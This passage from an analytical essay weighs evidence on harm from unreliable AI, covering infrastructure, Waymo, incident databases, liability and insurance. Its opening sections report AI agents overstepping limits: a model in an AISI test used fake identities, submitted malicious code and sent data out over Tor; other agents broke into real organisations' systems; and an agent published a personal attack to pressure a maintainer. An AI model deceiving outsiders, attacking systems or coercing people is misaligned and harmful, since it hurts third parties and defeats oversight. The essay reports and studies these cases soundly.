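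The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour, but the behavior had started three days earlier.

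AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

### Unreliability or competent misconduct

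This was arguably an error. In some runs, a mistake in AISI's prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 also often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. If that reasoning led it to attack, it made a factual error, much as a chatbot might get a date wrong.

Later tests make this explanation less convincing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the task in simulations and found that the model had invalid reasons for thinking people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In July, AISI had also seen unauthorized actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

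The worst run is therefore better described as competent misconduct. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. More accuracy wouldn't have helped, since a more skilled agent might have written malicious code that the maintainer didn't recognize. This is misalignment, and it counts against the view that error is the main thing to fear from AI.

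The incident still supports two parts of the reliability critics' argument. The behavior was hard to predict, because most of Mythos 5's runs went as intended, and someone who had watched several might have trusted the next one. The testers also trusted the models too much. AISI explains that it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told not to deceive outsiders.

Error played a larger part in four other incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In tests built by an outside company, Claude models were told they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them, and they broke into real organisations' systems. The models were wrong about where they were because people had misinformed them. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed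 the fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August.

Newer models don't all behave better. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether newer Claude models improved because of better training or are just better at detecting tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

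In August, AISI said there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But a milder case had already occurred in ordinary use. Anthropic's research blog (2026) recounts that a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It planted no malicious code, but it too tried to pressure a volunteer who had turned it down.

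### Power, water and factories

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and assembly lines. The agencies accept that AI can be useful there, for example to predict when a machine will need repair. But they advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because the models may not be reliable enough.

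A conventional safety device always shuts down a boiler at the same pressure, and engineers can test it in advance. A language model making this safety decision might handle an unusual fault more intelligently, but nobody could test its response to every wording of every sensor report.

The agencies also want operators to keep a human in the loop, maintain their manual skills, and have a safe way to keep operating if the AI fails. They recommend sending data out of the control network for analysis, so that the AI doesn't need constant access to the equipment. The AI then can't operate the equipment itself, although it can still give bad advice.

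The guidance deals mainly with risks rather than past accidents. None of the agent failures described above affected equipment that supplies power or water, but people fear much larger failures. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The lost databases and the 13-hour interruption to a spending tracker do little to confirm that forecast.

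Keeping AI away from control equipment may not be enough to prevent shutdowns. In 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline for several days as a precaution, although the attack wasn't known to have reached the controls. An AI agent that wrecked a utility's billing or scheduling system could cause a similar shutdown, but no case has been confirmed.

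### Whether narrow permissions and backups are enough

Many engineers would tell the critics that an agent doesn't have to be reliable if it can't do much damage. The theatre could give its agent a login that allows refunds only for Friday's bookings, up to the ticket price. Staff could check the first five refunds before releasing the rest, and keep a copy of the bookings somewhere the agent can't reach.

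This is a strong reply, because narrower permissions would probably have prevented the failures at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon. They can also prevent misconduct. Mythos 5 couldn't have contacted the maintainer if AISI had limited its internet access to the tools it needed.

Limiting an agent's permissions can't remove the risk in the job itself. An agent that issues refunds can pay the wrong people, and one that answers customers can send them false information. Backups have to be separate from what they protect, as PocketOS found out, and they don't help when a customer list leaks. Staged approval brings back automation bias, since a manager who has approved 200 correct refunds may not read the next one.

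Evidence on how widely people use these safeguards is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of actions that agents took through its models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that would still be 8,000 in every million actions. These figures are reassuring, but Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and often couldn't see what happened outside the model.

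The same study found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The increase could be a sign of growing overtrust. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble, which could be the better check.

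IBM's 2025 study of organisations with data breaches found that 13% had suffered a breach involving an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on access to AI. Without the same figure for organisations that had no breach, we can't tell how much the controls help.

Even expert organisations leave gaps. AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, but it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for this type of test and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable.

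## Whether incident records bear out the warnings

Critics have warned about unreliable AI for more than a decade, so some of their warnings are old enough to check. Such a check can easily be too generous to the critics, because anyone who predicts that a technology will cause harm can eventually find an example.

Here a warning counts as borne out only if it appeared before the event, it named the kind of harm that occurred, and the harm came from misplaced trust in something a system got wrong, including a danger it failed to notice. Harm from deliberate misuse, such as fraud, or from emotional dependence on a chatbot doesn't count. Both are serious, but making AI more reliable wouldn't necessarily prevent them, and it might make phishing emails more convincing.

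The table scores seven warnings, two by Cummings and five by Marcus. Cummings's come from *Hands Off* (2016), written testimony to a US Senate committee. Marcus's come from a forecast for WIRED magazine; a December 2022 essay that a computing magazine republished as *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (2022); an April 2023 essay; and a television appearance described in Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

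| Date | Warning | What happened | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Cummings: people will trust "autopilot" too far | A Tesla driver died within eight weeks, and investigators cited overreliance | Yes |
| March 2016 | Cummings: cars are not ready to go without a human driver | California was requiring a human in the driver's seat | Untested |
| December 2022 | Marcus: 2023 will bring the first death linked to a chatbot | A Belgian man's suicide made news in March 2023 | No, mainly emotional dependence |
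| December 2022 | Marcus: language models will spread misinformation and scam sites | Marcus lists disinformation and scams among today's harms | No, misuse |
| April 2023 | Marcus: incompetent advice from chatbots will harm people's health | Bad advice is well documented, but nobody has counted the injuries | Unproven |
| April 2023 | Marcus: significant disruption of employment in the medium term | Marcus called the effects modest in October 2026 | No, not so far |
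| October 2026 | Marcus: AI will cause loss of life | Only two months have passed | Too early |

### From the warning to the harm

Cummings told senators on 15 March 2016 that people would "get in the back seat" when they thought their cars were on autopilot. In a 2014 article attached to the testimony, Cummings and Jason Ryan warned that automation would bore drivers and slow their reactions in an emergency.

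On 7 May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck that was turning across a Florida highway. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to "overreliance on vehicle automation". The board also faulted Autopilot's design for letting drivers disengage from driving for long periods.

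The mechanism is the one Cummings warned about, although Cummings spoke of people leaving the driver's seat and the NTSB describes a driver who stopped paying attention. After a very similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, the NTSB again cited overreliance and criticized Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. These findings are unusually good evidence of cause because investigators had the car's own data, but they don't show whether drivers using Autopilot died more often than other drivers.

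Marcus's forecast of a death is harder to judge. He wrote it in August 2022, and WIRED published it that December. In March 2023, news reports said that a Belgian man had killed himself after weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot.

Marcus, in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, calls the prediction "on-target". It was a good forecast, since it gave a year, suggested that the death might be a suicide and anticipated that the cause would be hard to prove. The death is weaker evidence that people come to harm by believing errors, because the man had grown close to the chatbot and, as Marcus accepts, was already vulnerable.

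One could reasonably apply a looser rule and count this case as partial support for the warnings. The man seems to have believed that Eliza could save humanity, which is extreme overtrust, and Marcus argues that a competent therapist would have recognized the danger and urged immediate care. The wrongful-death suits that families have since brought against OpenAI also mostly concern suicides, and they are hard to classify for the same reason.

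The misinformation warning involves a different mechanism. In *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, the original version of the December 2022 essay, Marcus argues that language models' inconsistency doesn't matter as long as they let propagandists produce far more text. On that view, better models wouldn't reduce the harm.

Most of the harms that Marcus emphasizes today are also of this kind. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists fake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, and harm to artists and writers. The listed harm closest to overtrust is "cognitive surrender", or letting a machine do one's thinking. Marcus also writes that effects on employment have been "more modest than some people expected".

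Marcus's October 2026 warning of deaths is hard to score because it has no deadline and almost any AI-related death could seem to confirm it. A few days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that every minute of delay "risks disaster". Events can't prove that claim wrong, because a risk can be real even if nothing happens. Gartner's forecast of an infrastructure shutdown by 2028 is much easier to score because it specifies the cause, the harm and the date.

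Cummings's warning about driverless cars has the opposite problem. If regulators heed a warning, nobody finds out whether it would have come true, and this one concerned the cars of 2016, which companies couldn't yet use widely without a human driver.

Only one of the seven warnings passes, but that isn't a success rate, because two people made all seven and a different selection could give a different result. The table also leaves out some of the clearest cases of misplaced trust, such as the fake citations in court filings and, if officials' accounts are right, the strike on the school in Minab.

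### How the incident databases collect cases

Two public databases try to record AI incidents more systematically. The AI Incident Database collects media reports, and members of the public can add to it. Editors number each incident and group the reports about it. According to Atherton (2026), they added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automated monitor of news reports. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. The monitor then picks out AI incidents and hazards. A hazard could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet done so.

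On 5 December 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. That is 12 times the number in the AI Incident Database, although both try to cover the whole world. The totals differ because the two collect and define cases differently, so neither total measures how often AI has caused harm.

Many entries also have nothing to do with unreliable AI. The newest one in the OECD monitor that day concerned South Korean students who had used AI to cheat in exams, which can do harm even when the AI's answers are correct. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, cyberattacks, privacy and child safety. To count harms from errors that people trusted, someone would have to read the cases and decide which ones qualify.

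Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 109 new entries for February to April. The 148 for the next three months are 36% more, but the editors had also been working through older reports, including a large group from Kosovo and several cases involving self-driving vehicles. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the counts for past years also keep changing.

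Duplicates are a particular risk for an automated system. The Minab strike made news in February, when it happened, and again in March, July and September as new details emerged. Software that groups articles by event could file these reports as one case or as four.

As with court filings, the most serious gap is that the records don't count how often AI is used. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If AI use doubled each year over those years, incidents per use fell by a quarter each year. Journalists may also have become more interested in AI failures, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that only compares one kind of news story with another.

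Press reports also miss harm that nobody recognizes. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is indigestion, and he goes to bed and dies of a heart attack. The doctor will record the death as a heart attack, and his family may never look at the conversation. But a chatbot that insults a customer may be in the news within hours. The databases therefore include many cases that don't support the critics' argument and leave out many that would.

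### Why ECRI ranked chatbots first

ECRI, an American nonprofit that tests medical devices and investigates accidents, publishes a list of the ten biggest health technology hazards each year. Its 2026 list, announced in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, ranked misuse of AI chatbots first, sudden losses of access to hospital computer systems second, and fake and substandard medical products third.

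ECRI uses "misuse" to mean something close to overtrust, not fraud. It is worried about patients and clinicians who rely on general chatbots that nobody has validated for medical use. It says chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

In its own test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether a return electrode could go over a patient's shoulder blade. The electrode is a pad that carries current safely out of the body when a surgeon cuts with an electrical instrument. The chatbot said yes, but a pad there could burn the patient. The test shows that a chatbot can give dangerous technical advice, but it involved no patient, so it doesn't show that anyone has followed such advice.

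ECRI's experts choose the topics using accident investigations, databases of reported problems and tests of devices. The ranking is a judgment about which hazards deserve attention, and the announcement doesn't include injury counts for any of the ten. A hazard could rank first because it is growing quickly or because hospitals are doing little about it, even if another hurts more people now. The ranking is good evidence that safety specialists take the problem seriously, but weak evidence about its size.

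ECRI's later work suggests that data on AI errors are still scarce. In August, ECRI (2026) opened its Problem Reporting Network to errors by AI systems and called for more data on them. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, says this addresses a critical gap. In November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI was looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices after installation, in cooperation with the US Food and Drug Administration. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals that buy such devices to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

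ECRI does not appear to have published a list for 2027 by early December 2026.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

The strongest counterexample to the critics' argument is Waymo's driverless taxis, which make life-and-death decisions thousands of times a day. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs them in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

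The table compares crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. The last two columns convert the results into approximate numbers of crashes over the whole distance.

| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 440 |
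| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 180 | 1,020 |

Waymo had 95% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicted, 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 82% fewer that caused an injury. The largest reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and the benchmark predicted 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 and the benchmark predicted 169. These figures count crashes regardless of who caused them, so they include those in which someone else drove into a Waymo car.

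It is hard to compare driverless cars fairly with human drivers because their crashes are reported differently. US rules require Waymo to report even minor damage, while many human drivers don't call the police after a crash. Waymo compares only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, which are less likely to go unreported. It takes the human crash rates from police records for ordinary cars on the same types of road, then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

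Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported, and raises the human rate to compensate. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

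Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but it publishes the data for anyone to check, and peer-reviewed papers describe the method. The result has also held up as the cars drove further. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a 92% reduction in serious crashes, and Quartz (2026) reports 94% at more than 220 million miles. The mileage totals overlap, so these results are not independent tests.

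Hawkins adds that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of its cities gets much snow. The cars can also ask a remote worker for information in unusual situations, so the record reflects the software and its human support together.

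Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, looking at their phones, or driving old cars with fewer safety features. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

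The biggest gap in the evidence concerns deaths. In 2016 Cummings cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Americans have about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance. If deaths occur at random, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of having none.

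Waymo has now driven almost that distance, but says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately, so it includes them with serious injuries. RAND's figure also applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A fleet with even one would need to drive further to reach the same confidence.

Even with these limits, the reduction in injuries is too large to dismiss. Greater use is also unlikely to cancel it out. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's taxis would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose.

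### What sets Waymo apart

Autopilot and Waymo's system both control cars, but Tesla asked its drivers to watch the road and take over when necessary. Bainbridge thought people were worst at this role, and the NTSB found that Autopilot's design let drivers neglect it. Passengers in a Waymo taxi don't have to supervise it. Waymo's remote workers respond to queries from the car, which is easier than staying alert for hours in case it makes a mistake.

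Waymo also decides where its cars go, and can keep them away from roads or types of weather it isn't confident about. The driver in Delray Beach could use Autopilot in conditions it wasn't designed for, and chatbot users can ask about anything. Waymo comes close to stating its product's limits, as Marcus and Davis wanted AI makers to do, although "city streets we have mapped" is less exact than an engine's temperature range.

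Errors on the road are also easy to notice. A crash leaves damage, sensors record the crash, and Waymo has to report it to the government. The company can then look for the cause and correct the software in every car. But when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice, its developer may get no sign that anything went wrong.

Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence against a general claim that AI can't be trusted with safety-critical decisions. It is much weaker evidence for using chatbots in hospitals or agents on live computer systems, where tasks vary more and nobody measures errors in the same way. It also supports the critics in one respect. Cummings asked in 2016 for rigorous testing and public data instead of demonstrations, and Waymo's record is persuasive largely because the company publishes such data.

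### How much harm the records could miss

Investigations like the NTSB's establish that people die because they trust a machine too much. No incident record shows how common this is across AI as a whole, or whether it does more harm than AI prevents by reducing human error.

The number of people harmed could fall anywhere in a very wide range. ECRI cites an OpenAI analysis finding that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed by following a wrong answer, that would be 40 people a day, or about 14,600 a year. That yearly figure is nine times the total number of incidents of every kind in the AI Incident Database, yet the harm could go almost unnoticed among the world's other illnesses and injuries. If the true rate were one in a billion, there would be about 15 cases a year. The published records aren't enough to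 determine which of these rates is closer to the true one.

Hospitals could narrow the range by asking patients with serious complications whether they had consulted a chatbot and what it told them. They would also need to ask about bad advice from websites, relatives and doctors, and whether any patients came in sooner because a chatbot told them to.

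## Whether markets, insurers and courts keep unreliable AI out of critical roles

Market pressure, insurance and lawsuits could keep the number of people harmed by unreliable AI low, though nobody has counted them. A hospital that relies on a bad diagnostic program will lose patients to other hospitals, pay damages when someone dies, and eventually be unable to get insurance, so it has good reason to avoid the program even if no law forbids it. If firms generally respond this way, critics are wrong to say that institutions give AI authority despite its failures, at least where mistakes are expensive.

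In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is a major reason AI spreads slowly where mistakes are serious, and they expect this to continue. They listed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". But they want regulation to fill any gaps, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

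The health-software company Epic sells a tool that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that comes too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why AI adoption is slow, but the example also counts against their argument, because hundreds of US hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers published the poor results in 2021.

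### When the threat of damages makes firms careful

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains how liability is supposed to work in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). A firm tries to minimize

spending on care + chance of an accident × damages it has to pay

If a firm must pay damages equal to the harm it causes, its costs match society's, so it spends the right amount on care. If it expects to pay less, it spends too little.

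Suppose a firm can spend $50,000 a year on testing an AI system, and this cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million error from 10% to 2%. The testing prevents $160,000 of expected harm a year, so it is well worth doing, but the firm may not think so.

| Situation | Expected damages the firm avoids by testing | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for all the harm | $160,000 | Yes |
| Victims trace only one error in five to the firm | $32,000 | No |
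| The firm has only $500,000 to pay with | $40,000 | No |

The last row shows the problem described in Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm with $500,000 can't lose more than that, so it treats a $2 million liability as if it were $500,000. Courts could in theory fix the problem in the second row by making the firm pay five times the harm whenever it is caught, but that wouldn't help with a firm that can't afford to pay for the harm even once.

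For damages to deter a firm, someone has to notice the error and trace it to the AI system, the victim has to be able to sue, and the firm has to be able to pay. Customers can also punish a firm without suing, but only if they know about the risk. Shavell points out that well-informed customers pay less for a dangerous product, which gives its maker a reason to improve it. Customers who overtrust AI don't demand this discount, so market pressure on its makers may be weak.

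Another gap is that most accident law makes firms pay only when they are negligent. A hospital that checks its AI as carefully as the courts require owes nothing for the errors that remain, even if it uses the AI on ten times as many patients. In the harm formula, negligence law can reduce the error rate and the share of errors nobody catches, but not the number of uses.

### A hospital, a software firm and an army

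| | Hospital: a sepsis alarm misses a case | Software firm: an agent deletes customers' data | Army: a targeting system proposes a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone notice? | Often not, since the patient was already ill | Yes, usually within hours | Yes |
| Can victims trace the cause? | Rarely without the hospital's records | Usually, from computer logs | Not while the records are secret |
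| Can the defendant pay? | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Can victims sue? | Yes, but negligence is hard to prove | Yes, within the limits of the contract | Hardly ever |

The family of a patient who dies of sepsis may never learn that there was an alarm, even though the hospital has the money and insurance to make it a good target for a lawsuit. If they do learn of it, a court may not think the hospital careless for using a tool that hundreds of other hospitals use. According to *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms*, many legal scholars have concluded that AI's opacity will usually make it infeasible to prove negligence or a defect. Some would therefore make companies pay whether or not they were careless, though the article argues that this would greatly raise the cost of compensating injuries through insurance.

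Pressure from markets, insurers and courts works best on software firms. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live data, the company's founder could work out what had happened, and any car-rental customer that lost its bookings could switch to another supplier. The main weakness is that a small software firm may fail before it can compensate its customers.

Markets, insurers and courts put almost no pressure on the military to keep out unreliable AI. After the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the government and companies involved in building the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat. The US later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, but as part of a settlement with Iran.

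US contractors have another defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects them from claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This gives a contractor a reason to warn the army about known weaknesses, but little reason to look for unknown ones. The army could still refuse to buy unreliable software, but the people who suffer most from a mistaken strike aren't the contractor's customers, so they can't put market pressure on it.

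Shavell's theory suggests that liability has an advantage when victims naturally see how the harm came about, as PocketOS did, and that regulation may be better when discovering the harm takes an official effort, as it could with missed sepsis. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little about risks and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

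### Companies that paid or changed course

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that the customer could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

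The ruling held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, but such claims are unusual. The tribunal handles small claims online, and people can use it without a lawyer. In an ordinary court, the case would probably have cost more than the customer could win. If the chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers and only one had sued, Air Canada would have paid for about a thousandth of the harm.

In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the approximately 440,000 Australian dollars that the Australian government had paid it for a report on the country's welfare system. The report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. The refund is evidence that clients can make a firm pay for AI errors, but Deloitte and the government both missed these errors before publication, and an academic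 who knew the field found them.

Some firms have reduced their reliance on AI after disappointing results. McDonald's ended a trial of AI order-taking at more than 100 drive-throughs in 2024, after customers posted videos of absurd orders. Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, but reversed the decision in 2025. The staff's union had said calls were increasing, and the bank admitted it had misjudged how many people it needed.

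These examples support the optimists, but they come from places where errors are easy to spot and correct. Driverless cars are a better test because their errors can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, is ahead of rivals that took more risks. Uber had to sell its driverless unit, and Cruise shut down. They think safety partly caused these outcomes. They also say that losing its licence was a major reason Cruise fell behind, so a regulator was partly responsible for a result that optimists credit to the market.

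### Whether insurance exclusions deter use or leave victims unpaid

Many US businesses have a general liability policy, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Until recently these policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI accidents by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains why insurers want to end this default coverage. For example, a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line could approve thousands of faulty parts before anyone noticed, and the insurer would face thousands of claims at once.

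The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, now offers optional clauses that exclude generative AI, meaning AI that produces content such as text, images or code. The broadest excludes any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. These are state-level records, so one insurer filing in 40 states could account for 40 of them.

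To see what an exclusion does, suppose a builder uses AI to calculate the strength of a balcony. There is a 1% chance each year that a mistake will cause $1 million of injuries, and the builder has $200,000.

| | Policy covers AI | Policy excludes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's own expected loss per year | $0 | $2,000 |
| What the victims get if the balcony falls | $1 million | At most $200,000 |

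The exclusion both deters carelessness and leaves victims unpaid. The builder now has a reason to spend up to $2,000 a year on checking the calculations, which is more than before but much less than the $10,000 of expected harm. A company with $50 million would have to pay the victims in full, so the exclusion would make it more careful without leaving anyone unpaid. The victims of small firms are therefore likely to suffer most.

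An exclusion also can't deter a firm that doesn't know about it. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally says many companies have lost cover for AI without realizing it. Kenneally's company sells evidence to insurers that want to price AI risk, so it benefits from concern about the problem. The claim is still plausible, because few people read every change to a policy when they renew it.

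There is little evidence yet that exclusions keep firms from using AI. Rosanes cites a survey in which 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025, even as the exclusions spread. The clauses may be too new to have had much effect. Jergler (2026) notes in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that nobody will know how widely insurers apply them until more policies come up for renewal.

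CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects a much larger effect. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), it argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. If so, blanket exclusions would keep out good AI along with bad, because they apply equally to systems that have passed careful tests and systems nobody has checked.

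Insurers could do more for safety by attaching conditions to AI coverage, much as fire insurers have long rewarded safer buildings. A few insurers already do this. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists one policy for AI agents that pays up to $50 million and is tied to an audit. Some British insurers now state explicitly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

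Even this kind of insurance can increase harm if it makes customers careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that it reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing outweigh the added carelessness. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer. He sees much less potential for small risks and faulty products, where markets already provide some discipline.

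Insurers say they can't yet price AI errors. CSIS supports this with losses it attributes to systems that confidently produce falsehoods, ranging from $812 for Air Canada to a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic. But that settlement was about copyright, and another example, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a deepfake fraud, so neither resulted from an AI system making a mistake. Losses from error alone may vary less than CSIS suggests, though insurers still have few past cases to learn from.

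### Contracts and competition

An AI developer can use a contract to limit what it pays for its model's errors. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a clinic pays $3,000 a year for a model and an error costs the clinic $1 million, it can usually recover no more than $3,000. CSIS says other developers offer comparable terms, and even large companies accept them because they have few leading models to choose from.

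A reasonable defence of these terms is that the clinic decides what to use the model for and who checks the answers, and the developer can see neither. But only the developer can retrain the model, so the company best able to reduce the error rate has the least to lose from the model's errors.

Consumer terms of service warn that answers may be wrong, and these warnings can help AI companies in court, as they did in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings meant that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the claim as fact. The journalist checked the claim and didn't publish it, but critics worry about readers who see the same warning and don't check.

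These terms don't bind outsiders. A patient who has never dealt with the developer hasn't agreed to its liability cap, but would have to prove that the model caused the injury.

Competition can also push firms to deploy AI too early. Suppose two tax advisers use the same model. One checks every return and charges $300, while the other checks nothing and charges $200. Their clients can't tell the difference until an audit three years later, and by then the careful adviser may have gone out of business.

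Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races are common. They mention garment factories, meatpacking and steamboats, where companies could leave others to bear the cost of poor safety, and say the races ended once regulation made the companies bear it. They also contrast transport, where people can easily connect a crash to a faulty vehicle, with social media, where even researchers disagree about which harms come from it. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A chatbot that gives health advice seems closer to social media in this respect, even though its errors can be as dangerous as a faulty car.

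### European product law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove that AI had harmed them. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

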